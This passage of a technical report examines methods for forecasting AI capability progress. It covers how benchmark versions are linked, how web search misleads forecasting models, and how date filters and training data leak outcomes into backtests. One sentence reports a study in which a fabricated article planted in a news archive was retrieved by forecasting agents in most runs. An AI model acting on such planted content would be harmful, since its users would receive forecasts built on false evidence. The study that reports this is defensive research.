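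Costa's figures describe a sample chosen partly to suit the intended analysis. Costa lists four known omissions and took 52 of the 71 main measurements from METR. The zero for open-weight systems is also specific to this sample. According to its own page, METR added horizons for DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and other open-weight models in 2025. Costa used only the current version of METR's data, which may explain the difference. A wider search would probably find more than seven systems with both numbers, but it would have to combine results from different versions of the test.

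### Linking two versions of one test

METR introduced Time Horizon 1.0 in March 2025 and later replaced it with version 1.1, which uses the same method on a larger set of tasks. Costa found seven systems with results on both versions and fitted the line

log₂(new horizon) = α + β × log₂(old horizon).

Costa estimates that β, the number of doublings on the new version for each doubling on the old one, is 1.206, with a 95% interval of 1.021 to 1.390. If β were 1, horizons on the two versions would differ only by a constant factor. Suppose a model's horizon on the old version is 8 hours and its predecessor's was 1 hour, an 8-fold increase, or three doublings. On the new version, that corresponds to 3 × 1.206, or about 3.6, doublings, which is a 12-fold increase. The interval for β gives a range of 8.4-fold to 18-fold.

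This difference can look like acceleration. If progress is steady and horizons double every six months on version 1.0, they double every five months on version 1.1. A pipeline that uses old values up to a certain date and new ones afterwards will show growth speeding up by about a fifth at the switch. It can avoid this by using one version throughout or by converting the old values with the fitted line. Even at the top of the interval, the false speed-up would be 39%, so the change of version alone could not explain a doubling in the pace of progress.

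The estimate is also fragile because it rests on only seven systems. When Costa left out each system in turn, the slope ranged from 1.126 to 1.275. A comparison this small has an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%, and detecting a 10% difference as reliably would take around 31 systems. Small studies that find a difference tend to exaggerate it. On the other hand, Costa's method treats the old horizons as exact, and random error in them would tend to make the fitted slope too low.

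Whether scores appear to rise faster on one benchmark than on another can depend on the scale used. Costa compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with different questions and answer options. Scores rose 1.312 times as fast on MMLU-Pro when measured in percentage points. In log odds, the corresponding figure was 0.976, with an interval of 0.793 to 1.159.

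This discrepancy can arise because the same percentage-point gain can represent different amounts of improvement on easy and hard tests. A model that improves from 80% to 90% raises its odds of a correct answer from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25. On a harder test, a model that starts at 50% reaches 69% when its odds rise by the same factor. Progress on the harder test looks almost twice as fast in percentage points but identical in log odds. Log odds suit scores that cannot exceed 100%, but Costa notes that this alone does not make them the right scale.

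Another break came in November 2026, when METR published its next update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less (METR, *November 2025 progress report*, 2025), and METR regards measurements above 16 hours on version 1.1 as unreliable. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). To link it to version 1.1, a forecaster needs models that both versions can measure well, which rules out the most capable ones.

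### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Statistical methods can estimate the links between many benchmarks at once. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α determines how sharply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty.

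Models that have been scored on several tests make it possible to compare the tests' difficulty. Suppose Kestrel has a harder successor, Kestrel 2, and both have a slope of 1. One model scores 73% on Kestrel and 27% on Kestrel 2. Since σ(1) is 0.73 and σ(−1) is 0.27, its capability is one unit above Kestrel's difficulty and one unit below Kestrel 2's, so Kestrel 2 is two units harder. A second model has been scored only on Kestrel 2, where it got 50%. Its capability must equal Kestrel 2's difficulty, so the formula predicts a score of σ(2), or 88%, on Kestrel. In practice the slopes are unknown too, which is one reason the method needs many overlapping results. Ho and colleagues excluded models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks.

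This method treats a new version of a test as a separate benchmark. It also needs no compute figures or release dates, so it can be used despite the gaps in Costa's table. Ho and colleagues obtained a series running from early models that would score zero on today's hard tests to models that would get nearly everything right on the old ones. Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

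The combined capability scores also predict results on a separate test, METR's time horizons. They explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

Ho and colleagues assume that one number can describe a model, which they acknowledge is false. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves locating images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four numbers instead, but four of its ten runs settled on a different solution, which moved the dates when AI would pass human experts by a few months to years.

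The method also does not restore information missing from the original records. Epoch AI, the research group behind most of this work, ran some of the benchmarks itself in a consistent way. It took other scores from outside sources, which often used different agent set-ups for different models. When a model had results under several settings, Ho and colleagues used the highest, which favours models that more people have tested.

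They also tried to detect sudden accelerations. In simulations with moderate noise, their test detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, but it also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations in which the pace had not changed. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the test detected every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct, so a pipeline should treat an alarm as a reason to investigate.

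Epoch AI now publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a change to the index's method meant to improve its uncertainty estimates. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a model's score can also shift when results for other models arrive. A pipeline should therefore store the date it downloaded each score, and a question about the index needs a rule for revisions. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the latest official scores at the end of the year and lets the resolver adjust them if their meaning changes.

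Converting the index into hours is riskier. Epoch AI reports that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so a score of 174, which is 24 points higher than GPT-5's, would imply 4.8 doublings, or about 64 hours. METR's measurements become unreliable at a quarter of that length, so version 1.1 cannot be used to confirm the estimate.

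*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares conversions of this kind with figures that OpenAI and Google published on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Real research tasks are messier than METR's, which could explain the gap even if the index ranks models correctly. Given the gap, though, a pipeline should not use a converted horizon to forecast how much real work AI can do.

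Comparing rates of progress on the index avoids this conversion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast on the ECI since October 2025 as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. That comparison still assumes that a one-point gain means as much near 170 as it did near 140.

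## How does search mislead a live forecast?

Tables of past scores leave out much of what a forecaster needs, such as whether a laboratory has announced its next model, so a forecasting pipeline gets this information from search. A single news item can matter more than any trend. On 27 June 2025, Elon Musk announced that Grok 4, a model from his company xAI, would come out just after 4 July. Alur and colleagues report that the market's odds of a release before the end of the year then rose to 95–99%.

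Search also introduces errors when it returns results that look relevant to a question but do not bear on its outcome (spurious retrieval). Current models forecast better with search on average, but search still makes some of their forecasts worse.

### From question to evidence

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, built a pipeline with a common design. A model writes five search queries, and the pipeline adds the forecasting question as a sixth. The pipeline retrieves the 20 news articles closest in meaning to these queries, and the model rates each article's relevance from 1 to 6. The pipeline drops articles rated below 4 and keeps at most ten of the rest, which the model condenses into bullet points. The model then makes five forecasts from these notes, and the pipeline takes the median.

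Each step can let in misleading results. On the Kestrel question, ranking by similarity may put a speculative article headed "Will AI reach 80% on Kestrel this year?" above the leaderboard, because the headline nearly repeats the question. The article is on topic, so it also passes the relevance rating. The summary may then leave out the date, or the fact that a score came from another version of the test.

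*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) compared what four search services returned in September 2026 for 150 unresolved prediction-market questions, mostly on sports and culture. Depending on the service, 42–66% of results had at least a third of the question's main words in their title or excerpt. Only 37% of the documents carried a publication date. Four in five web addresses appeared in only one service's results. Switching the service changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043, while the scores of four models reading the same results differed by at most 0.027.

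Some agents rarely open a page to check what a search excerpt leaves out. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduced FABench, a backtest in which each search result shows at most 500 characters. Claude Opus 5.5 opened an average of 0.8 pages per question, compared with 8.9 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

### Wrong subjects, rumours and recent news

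*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) examines how news changes a model's reasoning. The study used 150 prediction-market questions from January to July 2025, 25 each on politics, entertainment, sports, technology, finance and geopolitics. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered each question twice, once without news and once with up to ten news excerpts from a search for the question's text. Karkar and Chopra name three types of failure: definition drift, rumour overweighting and recency bias.

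Definition drift occurs when retrieved news changes how a model interprets a term. One question was whether MATS applications would open in March. Without news, the model interpreted MATS as an academic programme and gave a 58% chance of Yes, the correct answer. After the search returned pages about the Mid-America Trucking Show, the model lowered its forecast to 35%. Many terms in questions about AI can cause this error. For example, a news report may describe a model as "released" when only selected customers can use it, while the question requires public access.

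A model can also understand the question but apply evidence about the wrong event. Before an American football game, Claude Sonnet 5 mistook undated pages about a 2018 win for news of the upcoming game, according to Tao and colleagues. Three other models read the same pages correctly. Wang and colleagues describe a subtler error on a question about whether the US Mint would release a coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness by 15 September 2026. Models found that a gold coin takes months to produce and applied that timeline to every Trump coin, so they missed a $1 coin that the Mint released on a faster schedule. A pipeline could make the same mistake by applying the release schedule of a laboratory's largest model to a smaller one.

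Karkar and Chopra illustrate rumour overweighting with a question on whether tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025. They write that a model switched from No to Yes after reading that tariffs were likely to rise to 150%. But in their appendix transcript, the answer stays No and the probability of Yes rises from 12% to 42%. Some of this rise was reasonable, because the model also read that tariffs had already reached as much as 145%.

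FABench includes a clearer example, a question about whether India's space agency would launch its uncrewed Gaganyaan mission by 15 September 2026. Every model gave a launch at most a 40% chance when it could search only a news archive. Four of the eight gave it 50–75% when they had web search instead. Two of these four cited a launch window that had circulated on social media and gave it more weight than a newer statement by the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of 2026 or later. The agency did not launch in time. A leaked release date for an AI model could mislead a pipeline in the same way, because a leak often includes an exact date while the official statement is vague.

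Karkar and Chopra illustrate recency bias with a question about whether the S&P 500 share index would be above 6,050 two days later. Headlines about record highs and optimistic analysts raised the model's forecast from 34% to 54%, and the answer was No. One wrong forecast near 50% proves little, but the model's reasoning contains a clear error. It put the chance of the required 0.8% rise over two days at 45–55%. If daily changes have a standard deviation of about 1%, the chance is below 30%. The model got the index's current level right from the news but overestimated how often the index moves that far in two days.

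Recent news can also make a forecast unstable when a pipeline updates it repeatedly. Tao and colleagues had Gemini 3.8 Flash forecast each question again every two days. When the model was given only the latest search results, its probability changed by an average of 0.084 each time and moved in the same direction as the market price only half the time. When it was also given its previous forecast and its own short notes, the average change fell to 0.045 and the probability moved with the market 59% of the time. Accuracy improved only slightly, with the Brier score falling from 0.237 to 0.228. Notes can also preserve a mistake. Before Norway's central bank raised interest rates in September 2026, all four models kept stressing softer inflation in their notes while the market moved towards a rise.

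### Does news help on average?

Averaged over Karkar and Chopra's four models, the share of correct answers changed as follows.

| Category | Without news | With news |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% |
| All | 64% | 62% |

News made forecasts worse in three categories and better in the other three, and total correct answers fell only from 382 to 373 out of 600. Each category had 25 questions, so the differences are imprecise. In technology, for example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 68% to 52%, a difference of four questions, while GPT-5 stayed at 68%.

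The paper's Brier scores are less trustworthy. On geopolitics questions without news, GPT-4.1 answered 88% correctly but received a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities fell on the same side of 50% as its Yes and No answers, each correct answer would score at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not exceed 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. The scoring may have treated confidence in No as a probability of Yes.

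FABench has 287 questions in finance, economics, politics, technology, health, sports, culture, geopolitics and weather, with an as-of date of 1 July 2026. Agents built on eight models could make up to 100 searches and page reads per question, using an archive of earlier news and web pages that another model had screened for later information. Search improved all eight, raising their average on the Brier Index from 53.0 to 56.4, where a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50. This corresponds to a fall in the Brier score from about 0.22 to 0.19. Leaked outcomes cannot explain most of the gain, because the archive alone, which contains only pages saved before July, produced about four fifths of it.

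On each of 76 questions, about a quarter of the total, the models' average Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would score, both with and without search. Search improved the average from worse than 0.25 to better on 41 other questions, and did the reverse on 11. Sometimes the published evidence was wrong. Models gave a 72–99% probability that Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. It earned $43.1 million, less than every published forecast.

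A share of this size doesn't by itself indicate poor forecasting. Someone who gives 70% to every question and is right 70% of the time does worse than a constant 0.5 on the other 30%, but has a better average score (0.21 versus 0.25).

The two studies also differed in how models could search and how success was measured. Karkar and Chopra gave older models a few excerpts from one search, while FABench let newer models search repeatedly and open pages. The choice of measure can determine whether search appears to help. In *Hindcast*, the small model Llama-3.1-8B switched from right to wrong on 91 markets with search and from wrong to right on only 64, but its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.230 because it became less confident in its wrong answers.

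The results disagree most on technology, the category closest to AI progress. Search raised the average score on FABench's 27 technology questions by 6.3 points. The decisive evidence for such questions, such as whether a company will release a model on time, is often on the company's own pages. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 markets at five points in each market's life. Search helped every model overall but made six of the ten worse on science and technology. The average loss there was small and was measured on only 30 markets, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. None of these studies reports results for AI questions alone.

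FABench and *TimeSeek* are backtests, but Tao and colleagues recorded search results live, and all four of their main models also forecast better with these results than without them. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the Brier score fell from 0.300 to 0.218.

### When search finds nothing useful

If search fails, a model has to rely on what it learned in training, including outdated information about which AI systems lead. For example, if the best Kestrel score was 62% when the model's training data ended and is now 71%, a model that does not find the current leaderboard may forecast from 62%. It may also search only for the laboratories that led then and miss a newcomer that has since set the record.

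Direct tests of this failure on questions about AI are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from a test by Shan and colleagues, in which GPT-4.1, without search, did not beat the release-date rule on newer systems.

Tests in other fields show that models repeat outdated information. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tested twelve models on medical advice that had changed. They were nearly perfect on changes from years before their training, but on recent changes GPT-4o was right 76% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 87%. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared six small models on 3,511 samples each. Llama 2, which had the oldest training cutoff, gave the most outdated answers (190).

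A model with outdated beliefs can extend a trend that has ended. One FABench question was whether the Bank of Korea would keep its interest rate at 2.50% in July 2026. Without search, models extended a long series of unchanged rates and put the probability of no change at 60–83%. Search results showed that the bank's committee had split at its last vote and that inflation was accelerating. With this information, every model lowered its forecast to 30% or less, and the bank did raise the rate.

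Models without evidence also tend to be too confident. Without search, none of the models that Tao and colleagues tested beat a constant forecast of 0.5 on the live data. When models with search results still did much worse than the market, missing public information accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as misreading did. Before one album came out, every search service returned sales projections of at most 46,000 copies, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. However, a model that already knew the outcomes identified the missing facts, so it may have overestimated how useful they would have looked beforehand.

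An outdated search result can leave a model with a worse answer than no result would. Ahmed and colleagues gave models outdated documents on questions that they had answered correctly without help. With the documents, a Llama model got 30% of these questions wrong and a Qwen model got 37% wrong. Adding dates made little difference. But when the researchers specified in the prompt when the old advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 cases. A pipeline could similarly mark an old leaderboard as superseded and include the date of the change, instead of relying on the model to infer it.

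### How well do the remedies work?

The evidence is strongest for repeated search. In a backtest on ForecastBench questions, Alur and colleagues compared their repeated search with a single round of three queries.

| Search method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.123 |
| Weaker service, one round | 0.122 |
| Weaker service, repeated | 0.118 |
| Better service, one round | 0.117 |
| Better service, repeated | 0.114 |

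One round of search with the weaker service added almost nothing, which fits Karkar and Chopra's mixed results. Switching services helped about as much as repeating the search.

More searching does not always improve a forecast. In *TimeSeek*, Claude Opus 4.5 did best relative to the market when it made four to seven searches and worse when it made more, although it may have searched longer on harder questions. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a model learned from prediction-market outcomes when to search, and its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast while its accuracy rose. Wide searches also pick up more false reports. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) planted a fabricated article in a news archive, and rebuilt versions of two leading systems found it in about 90% of runs. The combined defences they tested discarded 39% of genuine news.

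Retrieved news can make forecasts worse even after filtering for relevance. Lu and Zhang tested a small model on 500 ForecastBench questions, of which only 15% resolved Yes. Retrieved news raised its average forecast from 33% to 49% and worsened its Brier score from 0.159 to 0.250. A stricter filter, together with a prompt to consider how often such events happen, brought the score back to 0.184, still worse than without news. Lu and Zhang changed the filter and the prompt together, so the result does not show how much the filter contributed. Part of the problem is that a relevance filter checks whether an article is on topic, so it can let through a rumour about the right model.

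Using only primary sources, such as a laboratory's own announcements and the official leaderboard, would have avoided the Gaganyaan error. None of these studies tested this rule directly. In the nearest test, Lu and Zhang kept only the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their archive, and the Brier score barely changed, from 0.250 to 0.248. But a frequent publisher can still repeat a rumour, so this result is weak evidence about primary sources. A pipeline that adopts the rule should remove other sources before the model reads anything, because the model may not discount them itself. When Lu and Zhang put different publishers' names on the same invented articles, the small model's forecasts moved by almost exactly the same amount whether the name was a major news agency or an obscure site. However, the rule would exclude accurate leaks, which may be the only evidence before an announcement.

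Comparing each forecast with one made without search can show when news has changed the answer. Lu and Zhang had their small model make a separate forecast from each article and one from no article, then took the median. This improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, but ignoring the news would still have been better for that model. For current models, the forecast made with search is usually the better choice when the two differ widely. In FABench, search moved the average Brier score across 0.25 on 52 questions, and the score improved on 41 of them. Before using the forecast made with search, someone should still check that its main source concerns the right model, date and event.

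## How does a dated search return evidence from after the date?

A pipeline in a backtest can make all the search errors of a live forecast, and its search results may also reveal the outcome. Many developers try to prevent this search leakage with a date filter, such as Google's "before:" operator, which is meant to return only pages from before the as-of date. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that search engines give each web address a single estimated date, based on signals such as when they first indexed it. The filter applies that date to the whole page, even though the text on it may be much newer.

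Suppose the leaderboard for the invented Kestrel benchmark went online in March 2025, and its maintainers add every new record to the same page. On the as-of date, 15 September 2026, the top score is 71%. On 4 November a system scores 81%, and the maintainers add a row. A developer runs the backtest on 5 December and restricts the search to pages from before 15 September. The search still returns the leaderboard, because the search engine dates the page to March 2025. The forecaster reads the November row, gives a probability of 99% and gets an almost perfect forecasting score without predicting anything.

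### How later information gets onto old pages

*Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports cases from an audit of Google's and DuckDuckGo's date filters. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. The filtered search returned a database of missile launches that had gone online in 2017, but its owners had kept adding launches through 2023. Many of the best sources on AI, including leaderboards, price lists and release notes, are also updated after they first go online.

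An old article can also leak later information through the material around it. For the same question, the search returned a 2016 article whose text contained nothing new, but the website showed a list of related articles beside it, and one excerpt described a launch in December 2023.

Some pages carry a false date. For a question about whether another country would join NATO before 2024, a search returned a page that gave 2020 as the year of its last update but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A pipeline that double-checks results by reading the date on the page would have accepted it.

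A forecaster can even learn the outcome from what a page leaves out. For a question dated October 2021 about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran from 1951 to 2025 and included no war. Similarly, a list of Kestrel records that runs to December without a score of 80% would reveal that the answer to the Kestrel question is No. This inference works only with sources that should be complete, because an event's absence from one news article is weak evidence that it didn't happen.

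### When only the ranking is new

Later events can influence a search even if every page it returns predates them, because today's search engine decides which old pages come first. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with the results restricted to before 2020. The first result was misdated and leaked later information. The second was an article on how the Electoral College works, which hardly anyone searching for "jan 6" would have wanted before the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. That article contains no later information for a filter to remove, but its high rank hints that the date will matter in American politics.

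The results of another search, for "wuhan" before December 2018, prominently featured the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous during the COVID-19 pandemic. The top five results of a search for "Yamal" in the first half of 2022 included a fan-forum discussion of the footballer Lamine Yamal, then 14.

Paleka and colleagues present such cases as strongly suspected leakage, since they have no record of what Google would have returned at the time. The institute might have ranked highly in 2018 anyway. For comparison, they report that a search for "October 7" limited to results from before 2022 prominently featured conflict in the Middle East, while "June 18" brought up nothing about the Battle of Waterloo, which was fought on that date. But the war in Afghanistan began on 7 October 2001, so that date already had a military association.

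Research on embedding models suggests how such a bias could arise. These models convert queries and pages into lists of numbers, and a search system returns the pages whose numbers are closest to the query's. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight embedding models on pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer they contained. The stronger a model's prior for one answer, the more it favoured the sentence containing it, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.52. The study used short artificial sentences and did not test events or dates. Still, a model trained after a small laboratory had set the Kestrel record might favour that laboratory's old posts in the same way.

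### How often date filters fail

El Lahib and colleagues based their audit on 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments, with outcomes from 2021 to 2025. They had a language model write 10 to 20 queries for each question, and they set the date filter to the day the question opened. They fetched about 100 pages per question from each search engine, for a total of 38,879 from Google and 34,454 from DuckDuckGo, which returned usable results for 389 of the questions.

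A judge model, gpt-oss-120b, scored each page for leakage from 0 (none, or nothing relevant) to 4 (the page reveals the answer). It was given the page, or the most relevant passages of a long one, along with the question, the as-of date and the true outcome. The table shows the share of questions with at least one page at or above each score, with invented Kestrel examples.

| Score | Example of later information | Google | DuckDuckGo |
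|---|---|---|---|
| 1: on topic but no help | New rules for submitting results | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2: weak hint | A remark that scores are still rising | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3: strong evidence | A record of 78% in October | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4: the answer | A record of 81% in November | 41.0% | 54.8% |

About a third of all pages contained some information from after the cutoff date. On Google, the share fell from 46% for questions opened in 2021 to 27% for those opened in 2025, probably because newer pages have had less time to change. Backtests of current models need recent as-of dates, so the lower rate should apply to them.

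The shares of questions with leaks depend on how many pages the search collects. A pipeline that reads ten pages per question would encounter fewer leaks than one that reads 100. More pages also give the judge more chances to flag a question by mistake. If it wrongly gave a 4 to one harmless page in 200, that alone would flag about 39% of questions with 100 pages each. Two people checked the judge on 134 pages and agreed with its exact score on 76%, counting 0 and 1 as the same. The judge had not given a 4 to any of the 87 pages that they scored 0 to 2. That is encouraging, but 87 pages are too few to rule out an error rate of one in 200.

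El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much the leaked pages helped a forecaster. They had gpt-oss-120b forecast each of 93 yes/no questions from 2025, after the model's training cutoff, with different sets of pages from Google.

| Pages supplied | Average number of pages | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.244 |
| No later information | 73.5 | 0.242 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 |
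| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 |

Clean pages gave no real improvement, while pages with strong leaks cut the Brier score by more than half. Some of that gain may not come from leakage, because the judge knew each outcome and could have mistaken legitimate evidence from before the date for a leak when it correctly predicted the outcome.

The gain also overstates the effect on an ordinary backtest, because all 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer. If leaks improved the score by the same 0.134 on 41% of questions and had no effect on the rest, the average would improve by about 0.05, or less if the leaked pages were mixed in with many clean ones. The best search method improved the score by only about 0.01 in the backtest by Alur and colleagues. A leaky date filter could therefore produce a larger apparent benefit from search than the real one.

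Tao and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using search results they had recorded while their questions were still open. After the outcomes were known, they repeated two queries for each of 60 questions with each service's date filter on. Gemini 3.8 Flash then forecast from the results.

| Search results | Results with later information | Questions with outcome revealed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
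| Tavily, recorded live | 3% | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, filtered afterwards | 18% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, filtered afterwards | 27% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, filtered afterwards | 17% | 43% | 0.194 |

The live results should contain no leaks, so the 10% that the judge flagged are mostly false alarms or outcomes that were already public. Exa's filter removed every result with a late date but let through undated ones, which made up 61% of what remained. Serper's filter still let through some results with late dates, and Tavily attaches no dates, so nobody can check its filter. These leaks appeared only weeks after the as-of dates, so choosing a recent as-of date offers little protection. The rates for AI questions may differ, because 44 of the 60 questions were about sports and culture, where outcomes such as final scores are easy to find.

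Alur and colleagues found much less cause for concern in their backtest. They estimate that about 1.65% of their search results leaked. Removing everything their judge flagged raised the Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161, and replacing the forecast with 0.5 on every question with at least five flags raised it to 0.1166.

The low rate of leaked results doesn't contradict the audit. If 1.65% of results leak independently, 81% of questions with 100 results each will have at least one leak. The small effect on the score is harder to interpret, because both checks depend on the judge. In a manual review of 502 search records, the judge caught 16 leaks, missed 9 (more than a third of the total) and raised 65 false alarms. The checks therefore bound only the effect of the leaks the judge detected.

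### Filtering out leaked pages

A pipeline can use a second model to filter search results before they reach the forecaster. Chai and colleagues built such a filter for live web search. It is given the true outcome and removes anything that reveals that outcome or is dated after the as-of date. On 61 past questions, the scores of five models fell by 25 to 37 points out of 100 when the filter was on. Without it, the models had unrestricted web access, so the drop measures leakage from open search rather than leakage past a date filter.

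The filtered scores also had a correlation of 0.92 with scores on live questions across 11 runs. But those runs came from only five forecasting methods, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems.

Filtering adds its own biases, which work in opposite directions. Paleka and colleagues point out that an edited article may originally have pointed to the wrong outcome. Suppose a journalist wrote in September that 80% on Kestrel was out of reach this year, then corrected the article in November. A forecaster in September would have read the misleading version, but in the backtest the filter removes the edited article, which makes forecasting look easier than it was.

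A filter that is given the answer can also make forecasting look harder. Chai and colleagues acknowledge that theirs sometimes removes articles that really were published before the date but strongly hint at the outcome. If a September article reported a leaked internal score of 82%, the filter might delete it when the answer was Yes and keep it when the answer was No. The forecaster would then see all the misleading clues but only some of the accurate ones.

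*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a backtest that combines four defences: a date filter, a model that looks for leaks, date limits on the forecaster's other tools, and a block on websites that publish the questions' outcomes. The date filter is still useful because without it the leak-checking model would have to discard most of what the search returned, but none of the four defences corrects bias in how the search results are ranked.

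### Archives and frozen snapshots

It is safer to search only material saved before the as-of date. Paleka and colleagues suggest limiting the search to Wikipedia and news sites with reliable dates, or keeping a separate index of good web pages for each period. A news archive would exclude the updated Kestrel leaderboard, but also the September version, which was the best evidence available.

Frozen copies of web pages solve that problem. FutureSearch stores thousands of pages when it asks a question, so its copy of the leaderboard would still show 71%. However, El Lahib and colleagues note that FutureSearch ranks the stored pages with live Google search, so later events can affect which pages its agents see first.

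Tao and colleagues freeze the ranking as well, by storing each service's results as they arrived. Their 14,377 search requests cost only about $130. A recording contains results only for queries made at the time. It works well for comparing models on the same evidence, but a developer who wants to test a new way of searching has to start a new recording and wait for the outcomes.

*Hindcast*, from July 2026, lets agents run new searches freely because its archive is a fixed collection. It contains about 221,000 Reddit posts and 18 million comments from 20 discussion forums, dated January 2024 to January 2026. The database checks the creation time of every post and comment against the as-of date, so an agent cannot retrieve a later one even if it ignores its instructions. The archive also excludes later edits to posts. A little information from after the as-of date may still get through, because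 the archive keeps only posts with enough votes and comments, and some of those votes and comments could have come later.

The researchers replayed 216 Polymarket markets, setting the as-of date to the day before each market closed, or to 31 January 2026 if the archive ended before that day. Nine open-weight models forecast each market with and without the archive. Search improved the Brier scores of eight models. Qwen3-32B had the largest relative gain, with its score falling 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179.

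The size of these gains is uncertain because the researchers kept only markets for which a model that knew the outcomes judged that the archive strongly supported the correct answer. This probably favoured markets on which Reddit pointed to the correct answer. Even so, search did harm on some topics, including technology and AI, where it caused a net loss of five correct answers across eight models. Reddit is also a poor substitute for the sources most needed to forecast AI progress, since it holds discussions of leaderboards and announcements but not the pages themselves.

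### Older ranking methods

Paleka and colleagues suggest avoiding biased ranking by using either a method that only counts matching words or an embedding model from before the as-of date, but they warn that both may find worse evidence. Tao and colleagues tested a word-matching method called BM25 on their recorded results. Gemini's Brier score was 0.249 when it searched the accumulated results with BM25 and 0.227 when it read all of them, a difference that could be due to chance.

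An older embedding model may be a better compromise when the as-of date is recent. *Hindcast* uses one from 2025, and most of its as-of dates are 31 January 2026, so for those dates, knowledge of later events cannot have shaped the ranking.

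## How does a model recall outcomes it is meant to predict?

A backtest can leak even when search is off, because the model may have learned about later events in training. Suppose a developer repeats the Kestrel backtest in 2027, keeping the as-of date of 15 September 2026 but using a new model whose training data runs to January 2027. That data probably includes reports that a system scored 81% on 4 November, so the model can confidently answer Yes. This can happen even if the question itself isn't in the training data, in which case searching for copies of it would not reveal the leak.

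This memory leakage can also come from facts that don't state the outcome. If the model has read that Kestrel's maintainers released a harder version in December 2026 because the old one had become too easy, it can infer that scores rose quickly in the autumn. The names of AI models give similar clues. According to Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), the company released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. If a model that knows only this is asked whether Claude Opus 5 would come out before October, it could infer that the answer is probably Yes, because version numbers normally go up.

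In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) told Qwen3.5-35B that its knowledge ended on 1 December 2019 and asked it to rank five healthcare companies by their share returns over the next six months. It ranked all five correctly, with the vaccine maker Moderna first. Its explanation mentioned the COVID-19 outbreak and a vaccine candidate that Moderna announced in January 2020. A model could have put Moderna first by remembering the pandemic, without remembering any share prices.

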